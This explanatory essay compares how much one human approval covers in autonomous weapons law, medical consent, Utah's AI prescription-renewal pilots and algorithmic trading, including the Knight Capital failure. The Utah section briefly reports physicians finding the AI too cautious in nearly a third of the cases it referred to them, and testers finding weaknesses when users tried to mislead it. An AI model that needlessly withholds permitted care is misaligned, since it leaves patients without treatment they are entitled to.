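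Sari thinks the ICRC asks people to do something impossible when they activate a weapon. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object belongs to a category that may lawfully be attacked, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. People can't do the last part at launch if the weapon hasn't found a target yet. A categorical ban on delegating legal assessments would therefore make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't conclude.

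Sari compares the Harpy with an imagined version of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets with machine learning. The Harpy recognises an enemy radar by the same emissions that make it a target, and it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Little judgment remains after the operator has decided that such radars may be attacked. The imagined bomb would search an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled artillery, classify each vehicle by learned visual features, rank the matches and track the selected target until impact. An error is more likely with this weapon, because a vehicle can look like artillery without being artillery.

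Sari has the better argument about the meaning of "verify". A commander can predict that whatever the weapon finds will be a military objective, but can't verify an object that hasn't appeared yet. The ICRC's limits are still a sensible response to the danger, because they restrict the weapon to situations where the prediction is nearly always right. The two positions are closest for an incoming missile and furthest apart for a house or lorry that becomes a military objective only through its use. The ICRC itself considers general target profiles badly suited to such cases.

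Weighing civilian harm raises a similar difficulty, since the commander doesn't know at launch who will be near the target. Sari describes three ways to deal with it. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, but most experts think that current AI can't make the value judgments involved. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which makes it much less useful. If the weapon then referred the decision back to a person, the risk to civilians would serve as a renewal condition.

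Armed forces already use renewal conditions for targets that people select. The British military manual requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they plan to attack must identify that person again. Unlike a fixed unit such as one approval per day, these rules allow an approval to last for days if nothing changes or to end within seconds if someone disappears behind a building.

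### Limits on scale in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017, and its chair has circulated drafts of a "rolling text" since 2024. Sari reports on the draft of 5 June 2026, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening.

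The draft excludes a weapon if the people responsible for the attack choose the "specific target or group of targets", so it matters how large a group can be. Four tanks parked in a row are easy to accept as a group that a person has chosen. If "the armoured brigade north of the river" also qualified, a commander could choose hundreds of vehicles with one decision, and the weapon would fall outside the draft. A version from March 2026 referred to the "specific target(s)", which is a little tighter because a collective label couldn't replace the individual targets.

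The draft requires a level of human judgment and control that suits the context for the weapons it does cover, and makes clear that this needn't mean constant direct control. It also calls for a human assessment of legal obligations. According to Sari, this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must answer for a process in which the weapon makes some of them. Several delegations have objected that the general requirement is too vague and that states understand it differently.

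The drafting has concentrated on limiting a weapon's types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements, rather than on defining an attack. The ICRC wants binding limits of a similar kind, together with effective human supervision and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Negotiators can agree on such limits even if they disagree about the unit. A weapon that may operate for 20 minutes, within two square kilometres, against no more than three radars can't do much under one approval, whether lawyers call the result one attack or three. The limits also reduce staleness. Moyes argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer operation both mean less human control. He concedes that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land, so a single limit for all environments would make little sense.

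Limits on scale cap what one activation can do, but a commander could activate ten weapons at once or the same weapon ten times in a row. A cap on engagements also raises the counting problem again, since the commander in Kwik's example fired 13 shots at eight tanks and could report either number. States would have to decide separately how often a person must make a judgment within the cap, and they have no agreed forum for negotiating binding rules. In November 2026, the convention's Review Conference continued the work on autonomous weapons without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

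### Twenty seconds per target

Even a rule that required a person to approve every target wouldn't guarantee that the person exercised much judgment. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to Israeli intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target early in the war and approving dozens a day. The officers interviewed said that this check was mainly to confirm that the person was male, and that officers knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

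The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. This conflicts with the anonymous testimony about what the analysts did, and that testimony can't establish how common the 20-second check was.

As the officers described it, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon system, because people decided on each strike. On paper, the unit of decision was about as small as it can be for air strikes, with one human decision per target. But at 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. Confirming that someone is male also does almost none of what verification involves in Sari's account. It doesn't test the reliability of the information, and under the US military's own manual, being a male of military age is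 not sufficient grounds for attack. Moyes made the general point in 2016 that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates that they should, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an order allowed Israeli officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The day after the order, the military added a limit of 500 civilians a day across all planned strikes, then lifted it two days later. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed but that its forces had continued to follow the law. Under the daily limit, officers could carry out at most 25 strikes a day that each endangered 20 civilians. Without it, 50 such strikes could endanger 1,000 civilians in a day, with each strike still within the limit of 20.

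## Medicine: what one consent covers

A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, unlike civilians near a military target, who have no say in the attack. The law on medical consent therefore starts from what the patient agreed to.

### Battery and negligence

A doctor who treats someone without valid consent may commit a battery, the civil wrong of touching a person without permission. If the patient agreed to the treatment but the doctor said too little about its risks, English, Canadian and most American courts treat the case as negligence. In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), an English court held that patients who understand in broad terms what the doctor is going to do, and agree to it, have given real consent, so a complaint about undisclosed risks is a negligence claim.

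A patient who sues for negligence has to prove an injury, and usually also that they would have chosen differently if properly informed. A battery claim requires neither, so a patient can win even if the operation went perfectly. But the court has to decide what the patient's consent covered before it can decide whether the surgeon went beyond it.

### When the surgeon finds something else

In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon examined her left ear properly for the first time and found it was in worse condition than the right. He showed it to her family doctor, who was present, and then operated on the left ear instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that he had acted skilfully and in good faith, but held that an unauthorized operation was still an assault and battery.

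The court used the unit that Mohr had agreed to, which was one ear. The surgeon could have described the whole morning as one treatment, since the patient, the specialty and the aim of treating diseased ears stayed the same.

*Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956) gave surgeons more discretion. A patient in North Carolina had agreed to the removal of her appendix. During the operation the surgeon found enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them, and she later developed a painful inflammation of the veins in her leg. The state's Supreme Court rejected her claim. It reasoned that nobody can make a complete diagnosis before an internal operation begins, so consent to such an operation is general unless evidence shows otherwise. A surgeon may extend the operation to a diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgment requires it. The rule applies only while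 the patient can't consent and nobody with authority to consent is immediately available.

The Supreme Court of India set a tighter limit in *Samira Kohli v. Prabha Manchanda* (2008). Kohli, an unmarried woman of 44, went to a clinic with prolonged bleeding and signed a form for a diagnostic and operative laparoscopy, an examination through a small cut. The form also stated that the surgeon might need to open her abdomen. While she was unconscious, an assistant asked her mother to agree to a hysterectomy, and the surgeon removed Kohli's uterus, ovaries and fallopian tubes. The court held that consent to diagnosis didn't cover this treatment. Her mother's signed consent wasn't valid either, because Kohli was a competent adult who would soon wake up. The judges accepted that the surgeon had meant to help her, and they awarded Kohli a modest 25,000 rupees and denied the clinic its fee.

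The organs were in the area the surgeon had opened, so Kennedy's geographical test alone might have allowed the operation. A better test is what the patient can still decide afterwards. Puncturing a cyst leaves the ovary in place, but after a hysterectomy the patient can no longer choose whether to keep her uterus.

The Indian court allowed a patient to consent beforehand to a procedure and to a further one that may become necessary, so not every step needs a separate consent. England's standard National Health Service form works similarly. It records extra procedures that the doctor has discussed, and leaves space for the patient to list any that mustn't go ahead without another conversation. The patient can therefore see what the one consent covers and remove procedures from it.

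### Emergency and convenience

Doctors may go beyond a patient's consent, or act without it, if treatment is necessary to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm to health and waiting until the patient can decide would be unreasonable. Two Canadian cases show how narrow this exception is. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it. The judge accepted that the patient's health, and perhaps his life, depended on it. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean section found fibroid tumours in the uterus and tied the woman's fallopian tubes to protect her from the dangers of another pregnancy. The doctor was liable because those dangers would arise only if she became pregnant again, so there was time to ask her.

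Tying the tubes while her abdomen was open was more convenient, since a second operation would have meant another anaesthetic, another recovery and more expense. But the patient could have weighed these reasons herself after waking, and she might have preferred a second operation to losing the chance of another child. If convenience were enough, one consent would cover almost any nearby procedure, since it is nearly always easier to do two things under one anaesthetic.

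An emergency doesn't override a refusal that the doctor knows about. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario doctor gave a blood transfusion to an unconscious woman who was carrying a card refusing transfusions because she was a Jehovah's Witness. He probably saved her life, but the court still held him liable for battery.

### What this patient needed to know

A consent can cover the right procedure and still rest on poor information. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small and she thought most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

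In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The court refused to reduce materiality to a percentage. It also warned that doctors don't meet the duty by overwhelming patients with technical detail or routinely collecting signatures.

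The Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), which the British judges drew on, shows why a percentage wouldn't work. Maree Whitaker was almost blind in one eye and persistently asked her surgeon about possible complications of operating on it. He didn't mention a risk of about 1 in 14,000 that the operation would damage her good eye. It did, and she lost nearly all her sight. The omission might have been trivial for a patient with two good eyes.

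A standard approval written for the average patient is therefore weak even if its scope is correct. It can list what the surgeon will do, but it can't account for one patient having only one working eye. Doctors retain some control over what they discuss. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the doctor decides which alternatives are reasonable, using professional judgment, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. The patient then chooses among those alternatives.

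### One consent for a course of treatment

A patient who begins chemotherapy usually consents to a course of several cycles, and someone who has dialysis three times a week doesn't sign a new form for each session. Under English government guidance from 2009, a valid consent lasts indefinitely unless the patient withdraws it, but doctors should confirm it again if the patient's condition has changed significantly or new information has emerged about risks or alternatives. Any long approval can go out of date, and these event-based conditions for renewal protect against that.

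Patients can also withdraw consent in the middle of a procedure. In *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), a Canadian patient became distressed during a scan of the blood vessels in her brain and told the doctors to stop, which they did. Once she had calmed down, she told them to go ahead, and a reaction to the last injection left her paralysed. The Supreme Court of Canada held that she had withdrawn her original consent by telling them to stop, but that the doctors didn't have to explain all the risks again because circumstances hadn't changed enough to affect her assessment of the procedure.

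The usual objection to long consents is that the right to withdraw only helps patients who use it. Someone who feels worse after the fourth cycle may not realise that stopping is an option, or may not want to disappoint the medical team. Withdrawal also can't undo the cycles already given. Doctors reduce the problem by checking blood tests and side effects before each cycle, so the patient decides once for the whole course while clinicians still make smaller decisions within it.

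### Standing orders

A standing order authorizes nurses or pharmacists to treat everyone who meets written criteria without asking a doctor each time. This enlarges the doctor's unit of decision from one patient to a group, but doesn't change the patient's. For example, a nurse may offer a flu vaccine to every eligible patient on a ward, and each patient can still refuse it.

US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, may use standing orders only if medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders approve them and review them regularly. The orders must also follow nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines, and a practitioner responsible for the patient must promptly sign each use into the medical record. For flu and pneumonia vaccines, the hospital can rely on a physician-approved policy if staff check each patient for reasons not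 to vaccinate.

Larger units can improve care when busy doctors often never make the smaller decisions. Dexter and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in 2004, at an Indiana hospital. When a computer reminded physicians to order vaccines, 30% of eligible patients got a flu vaccine and 31% got a pneumococcal vaccine. With standing orders that let nurses give the vaccines themselves, the figures were 42% and 51%.

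Vaccination suits this approach because the criteria are short and serious harm is rare. The order works less well when the important fact isn't among its criteria, since the doctor who wrote it never meets the patient. Experiments have also found that doctors may choose differently for a group than for an individual. A bedside nurse who feels free to depart from the order provides some protection against both problems.

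### Consent to studies nobody has planned

The Common Rule, the main set of US regulations on research with human subjects, allows an even larger unit. Under a revision that took general effect in 2019, people can give "broad consent" for their identifiable information or biological samples to be stored and used in future studies, including studies that researchers haven't designed yet.

A request for broad consent must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. It must also explain what researchers may use, whether they may share it and with what kinds of institution, and how long they may keep it, even if that is indefinitely. Unless participants will be told about each study, the request must say that they won't be, and that they might have refused some of the studies. If someone declines broad consent, an ethics board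 can't later waive consent for the same storage or use.

The warning that a participant might have refused some studies describes averaging quite precisely. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers from 1990, and many understood that it was for research on diabetes, which was common in the tribe. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migration. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples. The dispute predates the broad-consent rule, but a general form could produce the same disagreement today.

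Supporters reply that asking thousands of donors again before every study would be expensive, and that losing those who had moved or died would distort the results. This is a good argument for medical research that few donors would mind, but a weaker one for studies of ancestry or mental illness, which a form could list separately. Many institutions avoid broad consent because they would have to track everyone who refused. They can instead remove the identifiers, in which case the Common Rule generally requires no consent for later use.

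### Examinations for teaching

US guidance has moved towards a smaller unit of consent for sensitive examinations under anaesthesia. Medical students have long practised pelvic, breast, prostate and rectal examinations on unconscious patients, sometimes relying on a general line in the surgical consent form about trainees taking part. In April 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services told hospitals to obtain written informed consent before trainees perform such examinations for educational purposes. Patients may refuse these examinations.

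A patient who agrees to gynaecological surgery for her own benefit hasn't thereby agreed to a pelvic examination for a student's education. The examination isn't urgent either, since the hospital can ask her the day before. By Kennedy's geographical test it would look like part of the operation, because it may take place during the surgery, in the same part of the body and under the same anaesthetic. Under broad consent, someone can agree once to many unknown research purposes if the form warns about them, but under the 2024 guidance a hospital can't add a known teaching purpose to a surgical consent without mentioning it.

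### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether physicians can approve a whole system for renewing prescriptions instead of approving each renewal. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs used to treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The state temporarily waived its licensing rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service launched in January 2026.

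A patient proves their identity, uploads a photograph of the medicine label and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and may then authorize another 30, 60 or 90 days of the medicine. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients consent to taking part and can ask for a physician at any point. The patient therefore still decides on each renewal, and the pilot enlarges only the physician's unit of decision.

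That happens in three phases. Physicians first review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then every renewal after it has gone out, and finally only a sample. Utah has since approved similar pilots for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, and for Nolla Health, which treats acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published Legion's thresholds, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives Nolla's.

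| Pilot | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random sample, monthly |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next stage of 500 patients, daily | Sample, weekly |

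In the last phase, the most important human decision is the state's decision to let the system advance. After that, a renewal can carry a physician's name even if no physician has seen it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians approve refills either directly or through a protocol they set for the AI. Such a protocol is close to a standing order, except that no nurse meets the patient.

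### 250 of what?

The threshold for letting Doctronic's system act alone has also been counted in different units. The signed agreement sets it at the first 250 patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Doctronic was requiring physicians to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the contract used to let the whole pilot advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 within each medication group, and the office must approve each move to phase two.

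The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If each class needs its own 250 reviews, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class had advanced. Under a single total, the first 250 prescriptions could have been almost entirely for blood-pressure tablets, and blood thinners would have advanced on the basis of those reviews.

Within a group, an average can still hide differences between drugs. The original cardiovascular class ran from common cholesterol drugs to flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones. The office has since removed flecainide from the list. The blood-thinner class includes both aspirin and apixaban, and 250 good decisions that were mostly about aspirin would be poor evidence about apixaban.

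Even 250 perfect decisions couldn't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, a harmful error rate of just over 1%. A system that made a harmful error in 1.2% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 250 independent cases without one (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). For Nolla's 100 patients, the corresponding rate is about 3%.

### The results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The system sent the other 28% to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases.

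Doctronic's own physicians produced these figures from a small sample. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, that the disagreements generally involved mild risk, and that an independent evaluation has begun. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says that after about three months the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, and the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

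Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion. Doctronic's signed agreement uses the rate at which physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no figure for it. If the 97% rate continued into phase three, about 30 of every 1,000 renewals would be ones that neither physician would have approved. A check of 5–10% of renewals would include two or three of these on average, after the patients had already received their medicine.

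Another limitation of high agreement is that the reviewing physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Agreement therefore measures whether the AI reasons like a physician with the same file, but not whether the file is complete. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and both physicians could all agree on an unsafe renewal.

### The case against, and Utah's reply

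Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires reassessment, because doses may need adjusting and patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In its own letter, the American College of Physicians similarly described a refill request as a possible chance to notice that a condition is getting worse, and argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

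The state refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the safety of the pilot in April, but the board was objecting to where the pilot was heading. The state's power to modify or cancel the agreement at any time, and the requirement that it approve each advance, are more reassuring.

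Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a stronger reply, pointing out that ordinary renewals often go into a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited review of recent tests or changes in health. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorization. The board's unit of one careful judgment per refill is therefore partly an ideal. A clinician quickly approving a queue of renewals can exercise as little judgment as some insurers' doctors have when denying claims in batches.

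The same memorandum concedes that the comparison is inconclusive, because a pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient, whereas the AI has a text conversation and a record of which prescriptions the patient has collected. Neither reliably shows kidney function or blood pressure over time, information that matters most for the chronic conditions the pilot covers. The office considered requiring access to full health records but recommended only that Doctronic encourage it, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement could exclude them.

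The office instead proposed renewal conditions that depend on the drug. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about day 90 and have a physician's review twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. Long-term users of prednisone would need a visit at day 60 and then every quarter. These conditions make more sense than requiring the same approval for every refill, because they involve a physician when each drug is likely to cause trouble.

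Responsibility for mistakes is less settled. The agreement protects the physician named on a renewal from state discipline for relying on the AI, but injured patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice until the office proposed removing the clause, and the state now prohibits such broad disclaimers. The health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out whether the company takes on a prescribing doctor's usual responsibility. How federal law applies is also unsettled. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

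In that July report, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one during the summer. It also described phase two as a check of 10% of cases, although the signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the office treats any extension as a new decision, so approval of the deployment also has to be renewed.

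Utah has gone beyond renewals. Since the autumn, it has allowed Nolla's system to issue first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne, limited to treatments applied to the skin. A first prescription requires more judgment than a renewal because no doctor has yet diagnosed the patient, but the state requires only 100 prior reviews for Nolla, compared with 250 in each group for Doctronic. The lower number is defensible for an acne cream because a mistake will rarely do lasting harm.

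## Finance: what one trading authorization covers

US securities rules let a client approve each trade or give the broker discretionary authority, so that one approval covers every trade the broker picks, much as a patient can agree to a whole course of treatment. A broker who earns commissions has a reason to trade too much once the client stops approving each trade, so regulators specify who must supervise the broker. They later did the same for software that sends orders faster than anyone could approve them.

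### From one trade to a whole account

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms and writes many of their rules. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a broker may use discretion only if the client has authorized a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. Otherwise the broker needs the client's consent to each trade.

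A narrow exception covers timing and price. Suppose a client phones on Monday morning and asks the broker to buy 100 Ford shares at a good moment. The broker may choose the moment and the price because the client has already chosen the stock and the amount. This permission normally ends at the close of business on Monday, unless the client signs and dates a written instruction extending it. If the client had asked for "some car shares", the broker would be choosing the investment and would need full discretionary authority.

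The end of the day is a crude renewal condition, since a price can move more in one hour of bad news than in a quiet month. But the client, the broker and an inspector can all tell whether the permission has expired, which is much harder with a condition such as "until circumstances change".

In one situation, a firm may treat a client's silence as consent. When money market funds merge, for example, the firm may move the holdings of every client who doesn't object to another fund. It must first send clients a letter comparing the funds' fees and objectives, then wait at least 30 days. Money market funds are much alike, so a client who misses the letter probably loses little.

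### What replaces the client's approval

Once a client has granted discretion, the firm takes over reviewing the trades. A designated supervisor must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and frequently review the whole account for trading that is excessive in size or frequency, given the client's resources. The approval can come after the broker has entered the order, so it may be too late to stop that trade but in time to stop the next one. FINRA's *Rule 408T. Discretionary Power in Customers' Accounts*, which comes from the New York Stock Exchange's rulebook, also requires the supervisor to be someone other than the person using the discretion.

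The review of the whole account is necessary because trades that look sensible one at a time can add up to a terrible year. Suppose a client has $100,000, and over a year the broker makes 30 purchases of $20,000 each and sells every holding soon afterwards. If each of the 60 trades costs $400, the account must earn $24,000, or 24%, before the client makes any money. Regulators use two ratios to find such accounts:

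- The turnover rate divides the year's purchases by the average value of the account, which here gives $600,000 / $100,000 = 6.
- The cost-to-equity ratio divides the year's trading costs by the same value, which gives 24%.

In disciplinary cases, a turnover rate of six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading.

Clients who approve every trade have similar protection. Under Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 rule of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker who recommends a series of trades to a retail customer needs a reasonable basis for believing that the trades taken together are in the customer's best interest, even if each one would be when viewed alone. The broker in the example therefore couldn't defend the 60 trades by producing recordings of the client agreeing to each one. The client heard about one trade at a time and may never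 have seen the 24% figure.

### Parent orders and child orders

An investor who tried to buy 500,000 shares at once would push up the price. Brokers therefore use programs that divide the purchase into small orders and send them to several exchanges over hours or days. The investor's instruction is the parent order, and the pieces are child orders. At 200 shares each, this purchase would take 2,500 child orders. A person decides on the parent order, but nobody approves the child orders, so people review the program that creates them instead.

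*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) separates two kinds of trading program. An order execution algorithm determines how to carry out a purchase, much like the broker who may choose only the time and price. An investment decision algorithm determines what to buy or sell, which is closer to full discretion. If a person places every order that an investment decision algorithm suggests, the firm doesn't need the regulation's formal testing and sign-off for that algorithm. This exemption relies on the person to check each order, but it would also cover a trader who accepts 300 suggestions a day without reading them.

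### Limits for orders and sign-off for algorithms

In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. It requires automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market. Some limits, such as a maximum price or size, apply to each order, and others apply to orders sent over a short period or to apparent duplicates. Brokers must also set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole.

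The two kinds of limit catch different mistakes. A ceiling of $1 million per order wouldn't stop a faulty program from sending 5,000 orders of $900,000, worth $4.5 billion in total, but a firm-wide threshold would. It would also stop a trader who deliberately split a large order to stay below the ceiling, as people do with cash deposits.

Under this rule, people set the limits rather than approve individual orders. They review at least once a year whether the controls work, and the chief executive certifies that the controls comply with the rule. The chief executive's unit of decision is therefore a year of trading, which at a large broker can include billions of orders.

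The European regulation requires more named people to oversee trading at stages between the yearly review and the single order. Someone designated by senior management must authorize an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. Before deployment, the firm must also limit how many instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and the number of trading venues it may use. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk controller must monitor the algorithm live, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

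Under another provision, once an algorithm has applied the same strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. If the number were 10,000, one human decision would cover at most 10,000 repetitions. The firm chooses the number, so it could make this check almost meaningless by choosing 10 million.

The unit of decision can also become a single trade again. If the automatic limits block an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk managers must check it and a designated person must authorize it. The firm may override the limits only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, so a trader who needs one large order doesn't get a higher limit for the rest of the day.

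The sign-off rule depends heavily on what counts as a substantial update, and the regulation sets no numerical threshold. A firm could release twenty small changes in a month and treat none as substantial, even if together they made the algorithm behave quite differently. A separate rule reduces this risk by requiring a designated person to review every material change to the live trading environment, with larger changes reviewed in more depth.

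### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest US brokers and handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

That morning the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for retail investors. To take part, Knight had updated its order router, the program that turned parent orders into child orders. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no one checked the work.

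The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

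When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it received no signal that the customers' parent orders were complete. From 212 parent orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes, or almost 19,000 trades for each parent order and nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74.

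From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior employees then saw a huge position growing in one account, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. While the router was still trading, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

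### Which review could have stopped it

Approving Knight's 212 parent orders one by one would have achieved nothing, because they were genuine customer orders. Reviewers could not have approved each child order, because 4 million approvals at one second each take about 1,111 hours. Most of those orders would also have looked ordinary, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. The SEC's account allows a comparison with the other units Knight could have reviewed.

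| Unit of review | What the reviewer would have seen | Could it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| One child order | A small order in a listed stock | Very unlikely |
| One parent order | A genuine customer order | No |
| A parent order with all its children | Far more shares traded than the customer wanted | Yes, almost at once |
| The firm's total position | Billions of dollars in unplanned holdings | Yes, if the limit blocked new orders |
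| The software release | Seven updated servers and one old one | Yes, before trading began |
| A year of controls | An incomplete description of the firm's systems | No |

The most precise check would have compared each parent order with its children. If a customer had ordered 500 shares and the router had already bought 500, the next child order was wrong, even if it looked ordinary. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this kind. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

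A limit on the total position would have stopped the orders a little later. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted shares collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes. If they had grown evenly, the account would have passed the limit in the first second. Knight instead relied on people watching a monitoring tool that sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. The tool's reports were also delayed when trading was heavy.

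The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. A second technician could have done this, but the check had to cover all eight servers. A manager who reviewed only the new code would have found nothing wrong, since it worked on the seven servers that had it. The unit of review needed to be everything the firm was about to run, including forgotten code.

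The European rules might have helped, some more than others. An alert after five seconds would have come after roughly 7,400 trades. A kill function cancels unexecuted orders, so it couldn't have reversed the trades that were causing the loss. A limit on repeated executions would have suited this fault much better, because it would have disabled the strategy without anyone having to understand the problem first. The duty to review changes to the live system might also have stopped Knight from removing the good code. But Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, so it needed to disconnect the router before investigating, and its staff had no clear guidance on when to do that.

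The yearly review was far too broad to find one missed server, and it didn't cover whether the router could malfunction at all. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. Five months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by continuing to use test data after an exercise. Although the underlying weakness was wider, Knight treated the loss as one incident. It corrected the system involved but didn't consider whether others could also send erroneous orders.

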